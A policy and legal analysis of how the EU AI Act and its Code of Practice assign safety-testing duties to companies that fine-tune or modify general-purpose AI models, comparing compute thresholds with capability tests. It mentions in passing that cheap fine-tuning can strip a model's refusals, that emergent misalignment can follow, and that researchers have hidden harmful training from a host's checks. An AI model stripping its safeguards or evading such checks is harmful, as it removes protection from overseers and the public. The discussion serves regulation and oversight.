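**Evaluation and adversarial testing.** Every signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which a modifier can provide if it holds the weights but may have to request from the original provider if it trained the model through a hosted service. Samwald and colleagues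 consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory looked early for qualified ones and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe" to an existing one.

**Risk assessment and mitigation.** The signatory defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, usually as tiers of measurable capability, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market. Its safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. A modifier can't assume that the refusals built in by the original provider still work, because its own training may have weakened them. The signatory must send the AI Office a report on all this by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may allow up to 15 more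 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and submits an interim report.

**Incident reporting.** The deadline for the first report runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
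| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

**Cybersecurity.** The signatory must protect the model's weights against theft, including by insiders and outside groups. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Protection may also end once the company publishes the weights. So a modifier that starts from the best open-weight model and improves it isn't exempt while it keeps the improved weights private.

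### The whole model, or only what changed?

Recital 109 of the EU AI Act limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. In its Guidelines, the Commission applies this limit to each document required by Article 53. In the next section, on systemic-risk models, it says that the modifier must comply with the obligations for providers of such models, but it doesn't mention the limit. Orrick also mentions the limit when describing the duties under Article 53, but not those under Article 55.

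Other summaries are less careful, or at least more general. The law firm CMS writes in *General-purpose AI models* that a modifier's obligations "are limited to the modification itself", but it doesn't discuss Article 55 separately. In its general FAQ, the European Commission speaks of limiting the obligations for significant modifications to documenting the modification. This is almost certainly about paperwork, because the sentence goes on to contrast it with documenting the entire model. Taken literally, however, it would leave no safety testing.

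On the narrow reading, a modifier has to test only what its changes could have affected. A company that trained a model to write better software would test whether it helps with cyberattacks but not whether it helps with biological weapons, which would remain the original provider's concern. Recital 109 offers some support for this reading, because it refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models, which include systemic-risk models, and gives documentation only as an example. The final Guidelines also omit two statements from the European Commission's April 2025 draft: that a modifier's systemic-risk duties were "not limited to the modification conducted" and that the modifier should assess the modified model anew, using any available information about the original. One could therefore argue that the Commission changed its mind.

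On the broad reading, the modifier is responsible for the whole model. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires adversarial testing "of the model", and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Recital 109's example of adding to existing documentation also makes sense for documents but not for safety tests, because a modifier can describe a change separately from the model but can't run it separately. Suppose the original model knew a lot of chemistry but was bad at planning, and the modifier's training fixed the planning. A test of planning alone would miss the danger, which comes from the combination.

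The broad reading seems better. The Commission kept the structure of the draft, with the limit in one section and not in the other, and it may have removed the explicit sentences because it considered them unnecessary. It also says that Article 55 applies to modifiers because the original provider can't foresee the change in risk, and that reason fits poorly with leaving the original provider responsible for part of the modified model. But a company that took the narrow reading would have an arguable case before the Court of Justice.

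### What a modifier can reuse from the original provider's tests

Even on the broad reading, the modifier may not have to repeat all of the original provider's testing. The Code allows signatories to skip "parts of the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate". This provision was probably written for a developer with several versions of its own model. A modified model is legally a new one, so it is debatable whether the original provider's tests count as its "previous" assessments. One recital of the Code says more generally that signatories need not duplicate assessments that still suit the model's risks, and another encourages them to cooperate with modifiers and share information by agreement. Together these suggest that a modifier can rely on the original provider's results where it can explain why they still hold. To do this, it needs access to the results,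 which often depends on its contract with that provider.

The Code has a more formal shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has all the information it would need to assess them fully, including the weights.
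- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies if the signatory foresees no materially different way it could cause harm, if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and if no known difference between the two models would materially increase the risk. Minor gains are allowed if they don't materially increase the risk.

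A modifier can use this comparison only because the signatory makes it separately for each risk. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model's systemic risk significantly, so a modifier would find it hard to claim that nothing material has changed. But a company that further trained a model on software might show that it is no better at biology than the original, and claim the shortcut for biological weapons while testing fully for cyberattacks. The result is close to what the company would get under the narrow reading of recital 109, except that it has to produce the evidence.

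Downloading the weights of an open-weight model may not be enough to use it as a reference. The modifier might also need details of the training data or the original safety tests, which many developers don't publish. If it has less information, it must use a wider safety margin to allow for the uncertainty. If a modifier pushed a smaller model over 10^25 FLOP, the original was below the threshold, so its provider had no duty to assess it for systemic risk or to send the AI Office a report. Unless the provider did so voluntarily, the original can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before July 2025. The modifier could instead choose another model that it knows well enough.

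The shortcut removes only some of the signatory's obligations. For the risk in question, the signatory doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The signatory still has to carry out its own risk assessment and run the benchmarks. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the signatory has six months to find another one or do everything it skipped.

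Smaller companies may put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, make a single board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with monitoring after release. Recital 109 also calls for simplified compliance that doesn't impose an excessive cost on them. But they must examine the same four risks as large companies, to the same scientific standard. A company that can pay for the 6.7 million chip-hours needed for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may have a small staff, and it might find the compute easier to obtain than people who know how to test a model for biological weapons risk.

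## The critics' view: test for changed capabilities, not only for compute

Article 55 applies to a modifier only once it has become a provider, and a company that modifies a model using little compute may never become one. Critics of the one-third criterion think it therefore misses some of the most dangerous modifications. A short fine-tune on the right data can make a model much better at something harmful, or remove the refusals its developer trained into it, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. If the fine-tune stays below the one-third threshold, the company that did it does not have to evaluate the resulting model.

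Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, made this point a month before the AI Office published its draft. They compared several criteria a regulator could use to pick out companies that modify models, and rated compute as relatively easy to measure and likely to single out the companies with the most resources. But a compute criterion would miss modifications that use little compute and still increase risk, and a company could stop training just below the threshold or restructure its training to need less compute.

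Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, give the most developed version of the objection in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025). They imagine an organisation that trains a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to test the resulting bot, because the original provider didn't do this training and the rules for high-risk systems don't cover a chatbot. They argue from this example that some modifiers must count as providers, and the Commission accepts that. But fine-tuning on forum posts needs very little compute, so the organisation would probably still not count as a provider under the one-third criterion.

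*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest article by compliance practitioners on artificialintelligenceact.eu, argues that the compute threshold is of limited use because modifiers may struggle to estimate compute and because changes that use little compute can significantly affect a model and its risks. It reports that these limits came up in the public consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged them. The article leaves open whether a risky change that uses little compute makes a company a provider, but it describes two ways to handle the uncertainty. A cautious company treats every adaptation as a possible trigger for provider duties and documents it. A pragmatic company assumes that it has duties only if the change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold, and accepts that it may have to defend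 that judgement. The article's two case studies don't test the objection, since both companies built products around other firms' models without changing the weights.

Critics also complain that the Guidelines never clearly define "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 analysis of the Guidelines in which Koen Holtman and Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab argue that it is unclear whether certain modified models are unregulated. Chin also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two sources are not independent. Sun and colleagues also doubt that compute captures the right distinctions, because shallow fine-tuning can bypass a model's safety guardrails, while extensive changes to the weights may alter what it does comparatively little.

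The Dutch civil society organisation ALLAI raised a related but narrower concern. Its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), written before the one-third criterion existed, criticises a sentence in the draft Code that limited providers' obligations to the modification without specifying which providers it meant. ALLAI was asking for clarity about who is responsible, which does not imply support for capability testing.

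### Hacker and Holweg's test

Hacker and Holweg would extend Article 25, the rule on substantially modified high-risk systems, to general-purpose models by analogy. In their view, a modification is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, false or harmful output, or help with biochemical or nuclear weapons.

Hacker and Holweg reject two simpler ways of applying this standard. The first is to treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until comprehensive evaluations show that the model's risks are materially unchanged. This fits the Act's focus on risk, but many modifiers couldn't carry out such evaluations. The second is to treat small modifications as harmless by default, which is how they understand the AI Office's approach. Companies could apply this rule easily, but Hacker and Holweg call its assumption technically incorrect because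 even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", a significant and unexpected change in a model's behaviour.

Their own proposal, the compute and consequence scanning test, has two parts:

- **Compute.** A modifier above the one-third threshold counts as a provider. This part measures how much training the modifier did. It doesn't apply to changes that involve no training.
- **Consequences.** The modifier works through what could go wrong because of the change and whom it would affect. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they would occur and how hard they are to detect. If the scan points to major risks from the modification, the modifier counts as a provider however little compute it used.

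Either part is enough, unless the company produces extensive evidence to the contrary. Hacker and Holweg concede that a threshold of one third may seem too high, but they consider a high threshold justifiable if a scan always accompanies it.

A modifier falls under Article 55 only if the change concerns systemic risk. For any other risk relevant under the Act, it has the lighter duties of Articles 53 and 54. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on news reports about named people, and the model starts to invent criminal accusations against them. Hacker and Holweg would make the company a provider for documentation purposes, but leave open whether such false output could be a systemic risk.

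The following table applies their test to modifications that use well under a third of the original compute:

| Modification | Compute criterion alone | With the consequence scan |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Not a provider | Generally not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data | Not a provider | Provider |
| Removing refusals by altering the weights | Not a provider | Provider |
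| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Not a provider | Provider, unless tests show stable risks |
| Letting the model search an ordinary company archive | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Letting the model search a nuclear regulator's files | Not a provider | Provider, if the scan finds a major risk |

Hacker and Holweg worked from the April 2025 draft and, like Orrick, misread its threshold as a third of the original model's compute. The final Guidelines adopted that threshold, so the compute part of their test matches the current rule by accident. They also endorsed the draft's rule for modifications that push a model past 10^25 FLOP, because it would have stopped companies from avoiding Article 55 by splitting development between them. That rule has since been dropped.

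The test includes examples of major risks but no cut-off, so two companies could scan the same change and reach different results. Sun and colleagues object that sorting modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones only moves the ambiguity to the word "substantial".

Hacker and Holweg would also make an exception for a change that reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, if the reduced risks matter most for the system's intended purpose. But Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in their study for the Commission's research service that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose. Read literally, the exception might excuse a change that makes a model invent fewer facts and discriminate less but give better advice on making a pathogen.

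The last two rows of the table raise a further difficulty because Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters and architecture, which includes low-rank adapters but excludes document archives, system prompts and settings. A company that connected a model to a nuclear regulator's files would therefore become the provider of a model that, by this definition, it hadn't changed. Hacker and Holweg expect this only where the consequences could be catastrophic, and they would leave ordinary retrieval errors to liability law. It would be simpler to limit the scan to changes in the model and apply the rules for AI systems to everything else, although those rules contain no equivalent of Article 55.

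Hacker and Holweg also propose duties that fall between a provider's full duties and none. A company that makes a substantial modification would have to carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while one that makes a minor modification would only have to analyse the consequences internally and document the change. They suggested that the Commission introduce these duties through a delegated act, using a power granted in an update of the AI Act such as the Omnibus. The 2026 Omnibus did not change the articles on model providers.

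### Testing the original and the modified model together

Hacker and Holweg want the original provider and the modifier to share the testing. The original provider would test its model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. They also want the same tests run on both models and the differences examined.

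For example, suppose testers give each model the same 200 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the original gives usable help on 2 and the modified model on 30. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the modification is the likely cause. If the modified model had helped on only 5, the testers couldn't tell whether the modification was responsible, because two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by that much. Testers therefore need many questions to detect a change in rare failures.

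Comparing the modified model with the original also helps to settle who is responsible. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, an insurer's chatbot discriminates when deciding who is eligible for car insurance. If the original model also discriminates, its provider is ultimately responsible, but if only the modified model does, the cause must be in the fine-tuning data and the modifier is responsible. If the provider and the modifier both contributed to a harm, both may be liable.

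All of this requires access to the original model. A modifier can keep a copy of an open-weight model but cannot control how long a hosted model stays available. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository to which providers would submit reference versions of their models. In a lawsuit over harmful output, courts could presume that the fault lay in an unregistered original model until its provider showed otherwise. Hacker and Holweg accept that this presumption would need new legislation. They also propose a voluntary registry for modified models.

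Small companies that mainly customise existing models could limit themselves to consequence scanning, codes of conduct and documentation templates. That would be affordable, but these companies would skip the comparative tests, and they are the least likely to have run any others.

The classification would also matter outside the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg argue that every modifier who becomes a provider should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so be liable if a defect in the part it changed kills or injures people or damages consumers' property or data. This liability would give companies more reason to want a clearer standard than "major risks".

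### Comparing capability profiles

A consequence scan is a forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for ways to measure how much a model's behaviour has actually changed, and their first method compares capability profiles. Testers give the model questions that carry ratings for difficulty, and work out from its success at each level how capable it is in four cognitive domains:

1. attention and search;
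2. comprehension and compositional expression;
3. conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
4. quantitative and logical reasoning.

This gives four scores for the original model, O₁ to O₄, and four for the altered model, A₁ to A₄. The study proposes to add up the absolute differences:

d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|

If d exceeds a threshold, the altered model counts as new, or at least meets one condition for being new. The alternative is to take only the largest of the four differences. The choice between them can decide the outcome, as three modifications of an imaginary model with scores of 4.0, 3.5, 3.8 and 3.0 show:

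| Modification | New scores | Summed difference | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gain | 4.1, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Even gain | 4.5, 4.0, 4.3, 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Even loss | 3.5, 3.0, 3.3, 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The first model has barely changed except in quantitative and logical reasoning, where it has improved by 1.2. If the regulator sets a threshold of 1.8 for the summed difference, the even gain counts but this narrow gain doesn't. If it instead sets a threshold of 1.0 for the largest single change, only the narrow gain counts. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, the narrow gain, which the summed measure misses, is arguably more troubling.

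The third row shows another weakness. The formula uses absolute differences, so a model that has become worse at everything counts as just as new as one that has improved by the same amount. A company that compressed a model too heavily could therefore become the provider of a "new" model. The regulator could avoid this by counting only gains.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the summed difference because it takes account of every domain and because successive changes add up. If one company raises a model's reasoning score by 1.0 and a second raises its comprehension score by 1.0, the summed difference from the original is 2.0, while the largest change in any one domain is 1.0. This would help when several companies modify a model in turn, which the Guidelines don't address, but only if someone compares the final model with the original. If each company compares its result with the model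 it received, each finds a difference of 1.0.

Neither version can detect a gain that is too narrow to move a whole domain. A model could become much better at exploiting one kind of software flaw while its general reasoning score stayed almost the same. The study acknowledges this limit and recommends profiles for regulators who want to catch broad changes, arguing that they suit general-purpose models because the Act defines those models by their wide range of tasks. That is a good reason to use profiles when deciding whether a company should document a new general-purpose model, but a weaker one for Article 55, where a single dangerous skill may be what matters. The study also states that it did not focus on which changes turn a model into a systemic-risk model.

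### Comparing answers one by one

The study's second method picks up narrower changes. Testers give both models the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each model assigns to each option. They then calculate a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

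expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × w

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and w is the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1), which is one third for questions with four options. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and −1 means perfect disagreement. The altered model counts as new if the score falls below a threshold.

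Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence and each gets 80 right. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.65. If both are right on the same 76 questions and give the same wrong answer on 14 others, the observed agreement is 0.90 and CAPA is about 0.71. A comparison of total scores would show no difference between the models, and a comparison of capability profiles might not either, if the two models succeeded equally often at each level of difficulty.

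CAPA can also stay high when a model gains an ability that a profile would show. Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the altered model gives the same answers except on 20 very hard questions, which it now solves. CAPA is still about 0.94, although the model has reached a new level of difficulty. If testers used only those 20 questions, the score would be 0. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, and someone has to decide in advance which skills to check. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful for examining a particular domain, but think that covering a general-purpose model's whole behaviour this way would take an impractical number of benchmarks.

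CAPA can give a low score even when two models are identical, because the formula counts uncertainty as disagreement. This makes it awkward for this purpose, and the study doesn't discuss the problem. If a model gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, and testers compare it with an exact copy of itself, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, and CAPA is 0. Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a regulator would need to score the original against itself before choosing a threshold.

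Testers can't see the probabilities of many hosted models. They can then use only the chosen answers, which predict changes in behaviour less well. Nobody had tested the method's variant for questions without fixed options when the study appeared. That is a serious limitation for safety testing, because tasks such as writing a working exploit have no fixed options.

Both methods would have trouble with the removal of safety training, the modification critics mention most often. Removing it changes a model's propensities (what it tends to do) more than its capabilities. The altered model may have the same chemical knowledge as before but no longer refuse to share it. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a propensity profile, but leave this to future work.

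### Testing to find out whether one must test

Defenders of the compute criterion can point out that this research doesn't yet give companies a rule to follow. The study leaves policymakers to set the threshold for either measure. They would benefit from data the authors didn't have, such as how many modified models would count as new at each possible threshold. The authors also expect that determining whether a model's behaviour has changed significantly may be "moderately burdensome", but they don't estimate the cost.

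The AI Office's view that benchmarks were too immature is less decisive here because it concerned which models are general-purpose, not how much a modification has changed one. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) also allowed benchmarks in some cases. In one example, a model trained only on speech falls outside the compute presumption, but the AI Office concludes that it should count as general-purpose because benchmarks show it can do about as much as a text model. The Commission also asks for benchmark results from providers who contest their classification as providers of systemic-risk models. It seems willing to consider such evidence case by case, but not to require it from every company that fine-tunes a model.

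A harder problem with a capability test is that a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing, and it would find out only after paying for the training.

A capability test makes most sense for modifications of systemic-risk models. A company modifying an ordinary general-purpose model might run a whole set of benchmarks only to learn that it must write some documentation, and the tests could easily cost more than the documentation. For a systemic-risk model, a first round of tests is small compared with the full programme of Article 55, and missing a dangerous change is much worse. The Code of Practice already includes a similar test, since a modifier that claims its model is as safe as a reference model has to compare the two on lightweight benchmarks.

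Hacker and Holweg's scan is meant to make the first step easier. A company can look at its training data and intended use before it trains anything, and most would find nothing alarming. But a scan on paper can only pick up risks that somebody thinks of, so it is poorly suited to finding the unexpected changes that small fine-tunes can cause. Those changes are part of the reason Hacker and Holweg reject a pure compute rule. The company doing the scan also has an interest in the result. Hacker and Holweg write that firms "will – and should –" arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers.

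### The proposed experiment

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a way to avoid testing every model. If researchers could show that some easily measured feature of a modification reliably predicts how much behaviour changes, companies could use that feature as a proxy. Candidates include compute, cost, the amount and variety of data, the number of weights changed and the size of those changes. Each could be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model, as in the one-third criterion.

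The study proposes a separate experiment for each method of modification:

1. Choose the features that describe the modification.
2. Vary them systematically.
3. Apply the resulting modifications to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the features predict the movement well enough, derive a threshold for them from the threshold for capability change.

In the paper's worked example on quantisation, researchers would compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and check whether the number of bits predicts the change in profile. To examine the one-third criterion, they could instead fine-tune several models with, say, 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 33% of their original compute and see at what share the profiles begin to change. The three models are tiny by current standards, so anyone using the results for systemic-risk models would need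 to repeat the experiment on much larger ones.

Testing for changed capabilities may not produce a single threshold for all modifications. Low-rank adaptation uses less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of compute can have different effects depending on the method. The effect also depends on whether a modification adds skills or removes them, since adding them is much harder. The critics think a regulator could concentrate on the few methods that produce most modified models, which would probably mean setting several thresholds instead of one.

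Even a successful experiment would support the one-third criterion only for broad changes in capability, which are what the profiles measure. Testing whether compute also predicts the loss of refusals or a gain in one dangerous skill would require separate experiments with tests for those changes.

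## The view that testing should stay mainly with the original developer

Hacker and Holweg's test would make more companies providers. Other commentators want the company that trained the original model to do most of the testing. They would either set a high threshold, so that few modifiers become providers, or give light duties to those that do.

### The burden on modifiers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations using it in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. Those who modify models range from multinationals to individuals.

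Many companies that modify models would struggle to test for systemic risks. A modifier may know little about how the original developer trained the model or what its tests found, so it can weaken a safeguard without realising. The testing also takes rare expertise, and Williams and colleagues worry that the quality of specialised safety work would decline if many more firms had to do it. The cost would burden start-ups most, and they might stop modifying models or ignore the law and hope to go unnoticed. If they stopped, large developers would face less competition.

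European companies also had some reason to expect light treatment. They heard throughout the negotiations that the chapter on models would apply only to developers such as OpenAI and Mistral, as the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain* (2024). The sentence in recital 109 about companies that modify models was added during the final technical meetings, after the political agreement.

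These are good arguments against a low threshold, but they are weaker against the one the Commission chose. BSA (2025), an association of business software companies, objected to the April 2025 draft, arguing that adjusting a model for a narrow job, such as filtering emails, shouldn't bring the same duties as developing a large general one. At 500 tokens per email, a company would have had to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table on about 16 million emails to reach even the draft's threshold, and would need 10 billion emails to reach the final one.

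To reach the one-third threshold for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a company needs about 1.9 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost nearly $4 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A company with that budget isn't a hobbyist, so the burden argument is a better reason not to add a second trigger below the threshold than to excuse companies above it.

### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

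The lawyer Fabian Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties between companies:

- **Control.** The original developer chooses the model's architecture, training data and built-in safeguards, so it should answer for them.
- **Foreseeability.** The developer can foresee general dangers, such as help with malware or chemical weapons. A company that adapts or uses the model can better foresee the dangers of its own setting.
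- **Benefit.** Companies that profit from a model should bear a matching share of the responsibility.
- **Capability.** Duties should fall on whoever has the staff, computing power and access to find a problem and fix it.

He concludes that safety and transparency duties belong mainly with whoever trained the original model, and that fine-tuners should have duties in proportion to their changes. A small company that fine-tunes an open model for a niche use might only document the model's limits and test it for that use, while the original provider does the more demanding work of improving the model itself.

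This arrangement depends on the original provider having tested its model for safety. Teichmann writes that Article 53 requires model developers to take risk-mitigation measures before release, but that duty is in Article 55 and applies only to systemic-risk models. For other models, the small company may be relying on safety tests that the original provider was not required to run.

The principles can also conflict. Suppose a company downloads a systemic-risk model and trains it intensively to find flaws in software. The company chose the training data, should expect the model to get better at hacking, and earns the revenue. Only capability is a reason to leave testing with the original developer, and only a partial one, because that developer doesn't have the new weights. Teichmann himself argues that a developer gives up control when it releases weights freely, and that the burden then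 shifts to whoever takes and deploys the model.

He calls for guidance on when a fine-tuner becomes a provider and suggests looking at whether the model's behaviour has changed significantly or whether the fine-tuning is for a high-risk use. He doesn't discuss the one-third criterion, although it was almost a year old by then.

### Regulating the original developer first

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches for the EU and the UK, which governments could combine:

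| Approach | Possible measures | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | Registration, documentation, bans on training with weapons-related data | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification | Covers many small firms, which may be unable to find or fix the risks |
| Duties on original developers | Screening customers, restricting modifications, leaving safety margins in assessments | Covers fewer firms, several of which already do some of this | The regulator can't act against the modifier; developers may ban modification or monitor customers heavily; many measures are impractical for open models |
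| No new duties | Voluntary guidance, clearer liability rules | Avoids widening the regime; liability can cover risks nobody foresaw | Firms may ignore guidance; victims may struggle to prove who caused the harm |

They recommend voluntary guidance as a minimum. Where governments regulate original developers, those developers should also have to work out which modifications could make their models unacceptably dangerous, and guard against them where feasible. Direct duties for modifiers are justified in their view only if two conditions hold: the modification has raised risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely enough to have done so, and regulating the modifier as well would meaningfully reduce that risk. They suggest a test with three questions:

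1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, did it have other reasons to believe that the risk could be unacceptable? Signs include a warning from the original developer, a much more capable model in a high-risk field, or a substantial amount of compute.

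A modifier with duties would register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that the modifier has reduced it. It could do this by showing that the modified model stays within the original developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. Suppose the original model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and its safety case covers later improvements up to 45%. A modifier whose model solves 40% could rely on that safety case for this risk, but one whose model solves 50% would need its own.

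This proposal is stricter than the one-third criterion in one respect, because a company that deliberately trained a regulated model to stop refusing dangerous requests would have duties no matter how little compute it used. But the first question excludes companies that start from an unregulated model, even though Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could become unacceptably dangerous if someone improved it enough. A company that weakened safeguards by accident would also have no duties unless it had some other reason for concern.

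The comparison with aviation supports a high threshold for making a modifying company responsible, but not light duties for companies that cross it. In the EU and the US, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must test and document how they affect the whole aircraft, even if another company built it. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and regulators may treat an extensive redesign as a new aircraft.

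### What industry asked for in 2025

Companies responding to the AI Office's April 2025 draft mostly wanted fewer modifiers to count as providers. BSA called the compute threshold arbitrary and asked that modifiers count as providers only if their changes significantly increase a model's core capabilities and risks.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, asked the Commission in its *Consultation Response* (2025) to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary part of using AI unless it significantly expands the range of tasks a model can do or the kinds of data it handles. AFME agreed that compute was currently the best measure of how much a company had modified a model, but didn't want compute alone to make a company a provider. Under AFME's condition, fine-tuning that made a model far better at cyberattacks might still be treated as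 ordinary use if the original model could already attempt them badly.

AFME also asked the Commission not to count internal chatbots or services supplied within one corporate group. The Act exempts some internal uses, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think-tank series that Apple and Microsoft supported or advised, points out that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. A bank that heavily modified such a model for its own staff could therefore have a provider's duties.

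An unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, made more detailed requests:

- Companies should be able to use capability tests as an optional alternative to compute.
- The Commission should drop the rule that made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its changes took the total past 10^25 FLOP.
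- Platform operators and model developers should be free to agree by contract which of them is the provider.
- A modified model should pass the draft Code's benchmark comparison if it scores no higher than the original in most relevant categories, instead of on every benchmark.

The submission argued that the 10^25 rule might lead a company to avoid even small safety improvements to stay below the threshold, and that the company might not know the original model's compute. FIZ Karlsruhe, a research institute, similarly found in its *GPAI Consultation* response that the number of training tokens was harder to determine than the number of parameters for a sample of models. The Commission dropped the rule, which left the gap just below 10^25 FLOP.

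The benchmark request would have weakened the comparison considerably. The submission lists six possible categories, including software engineering and autonomous planning, which are probably the two most relevant to cyberattacks. A model that improved sharply in those two but not in the other four would have passed the comparison, though it might still have failed the draft Code's other conditions, such as the absence of new foreseeable risks.

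Industry groups and safety critics both ask for capability tests, but for different purposes. The critics want to cover dangerous modifications that use little compute, while BSA's submission would give companies above the compute threshold another way to avoid a provider's duties. BSA's test could serve both purposes if it replaced the compute threshold altogether.

Smaller developers also need information from larger ones. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft of the Code of Practice, Hugging Face worried about how weaker transparency requirements would affect smaller actors. Weaker requirements are also a problem for anyone who wants modifiers to rely on the original developer's tests.

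### Dividing the work by contract

If the original developer does most of the testing, it has to know what modifiers change, and they have to know what it found. The Act doesn't require modifiers to report their changes to the original provider, as Orrick points out, so the companies have to arrange this themselves. A contract could cover:

- **Test results.** The original provider shares its evaluations and warns the modifier about newly discovered risks. Teichmann wants the AI Office to publish standard clauses on risk warnings and cooperation, like those that exist under EU data protection law.
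- **Limits on modification.** The modifier agrees not to remove safeguards, for example, or train on weapons-related data.
- **Reports and audits.** The modifier documents its changes and lets the original provider check them. Orrick also suggests that the modifier pay for updating the provider's regulatory documents and cover any fines that result from its own breaches.
- **Notice near the compute threshold.** For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the contract could require notice at 80% of the one-third threshold, or after 4 trillion further tokens instead of 5 trillion. The companies could then agree on who would run which tests before the modifier became a provider.

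Companies can agree by contract who does the work and who pays, but probably not whom the Commission holds responsible, because the definition of a provider in Article 3 doesn't depend on what companies agree. This is a problem for the industry request to choose the provider by contract. Orrick suggests that a licence could make a company the provider if it releases a modified model under its own name, but such a clause wouldn't bind the Commission either.

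The original provider can enforce these terms most easily when it hosts the fine-tuning, because it can measure the compute and inspect the training data. Even then, researchers have hidden harmful training from a host's checks, according to Williams and colleagues.

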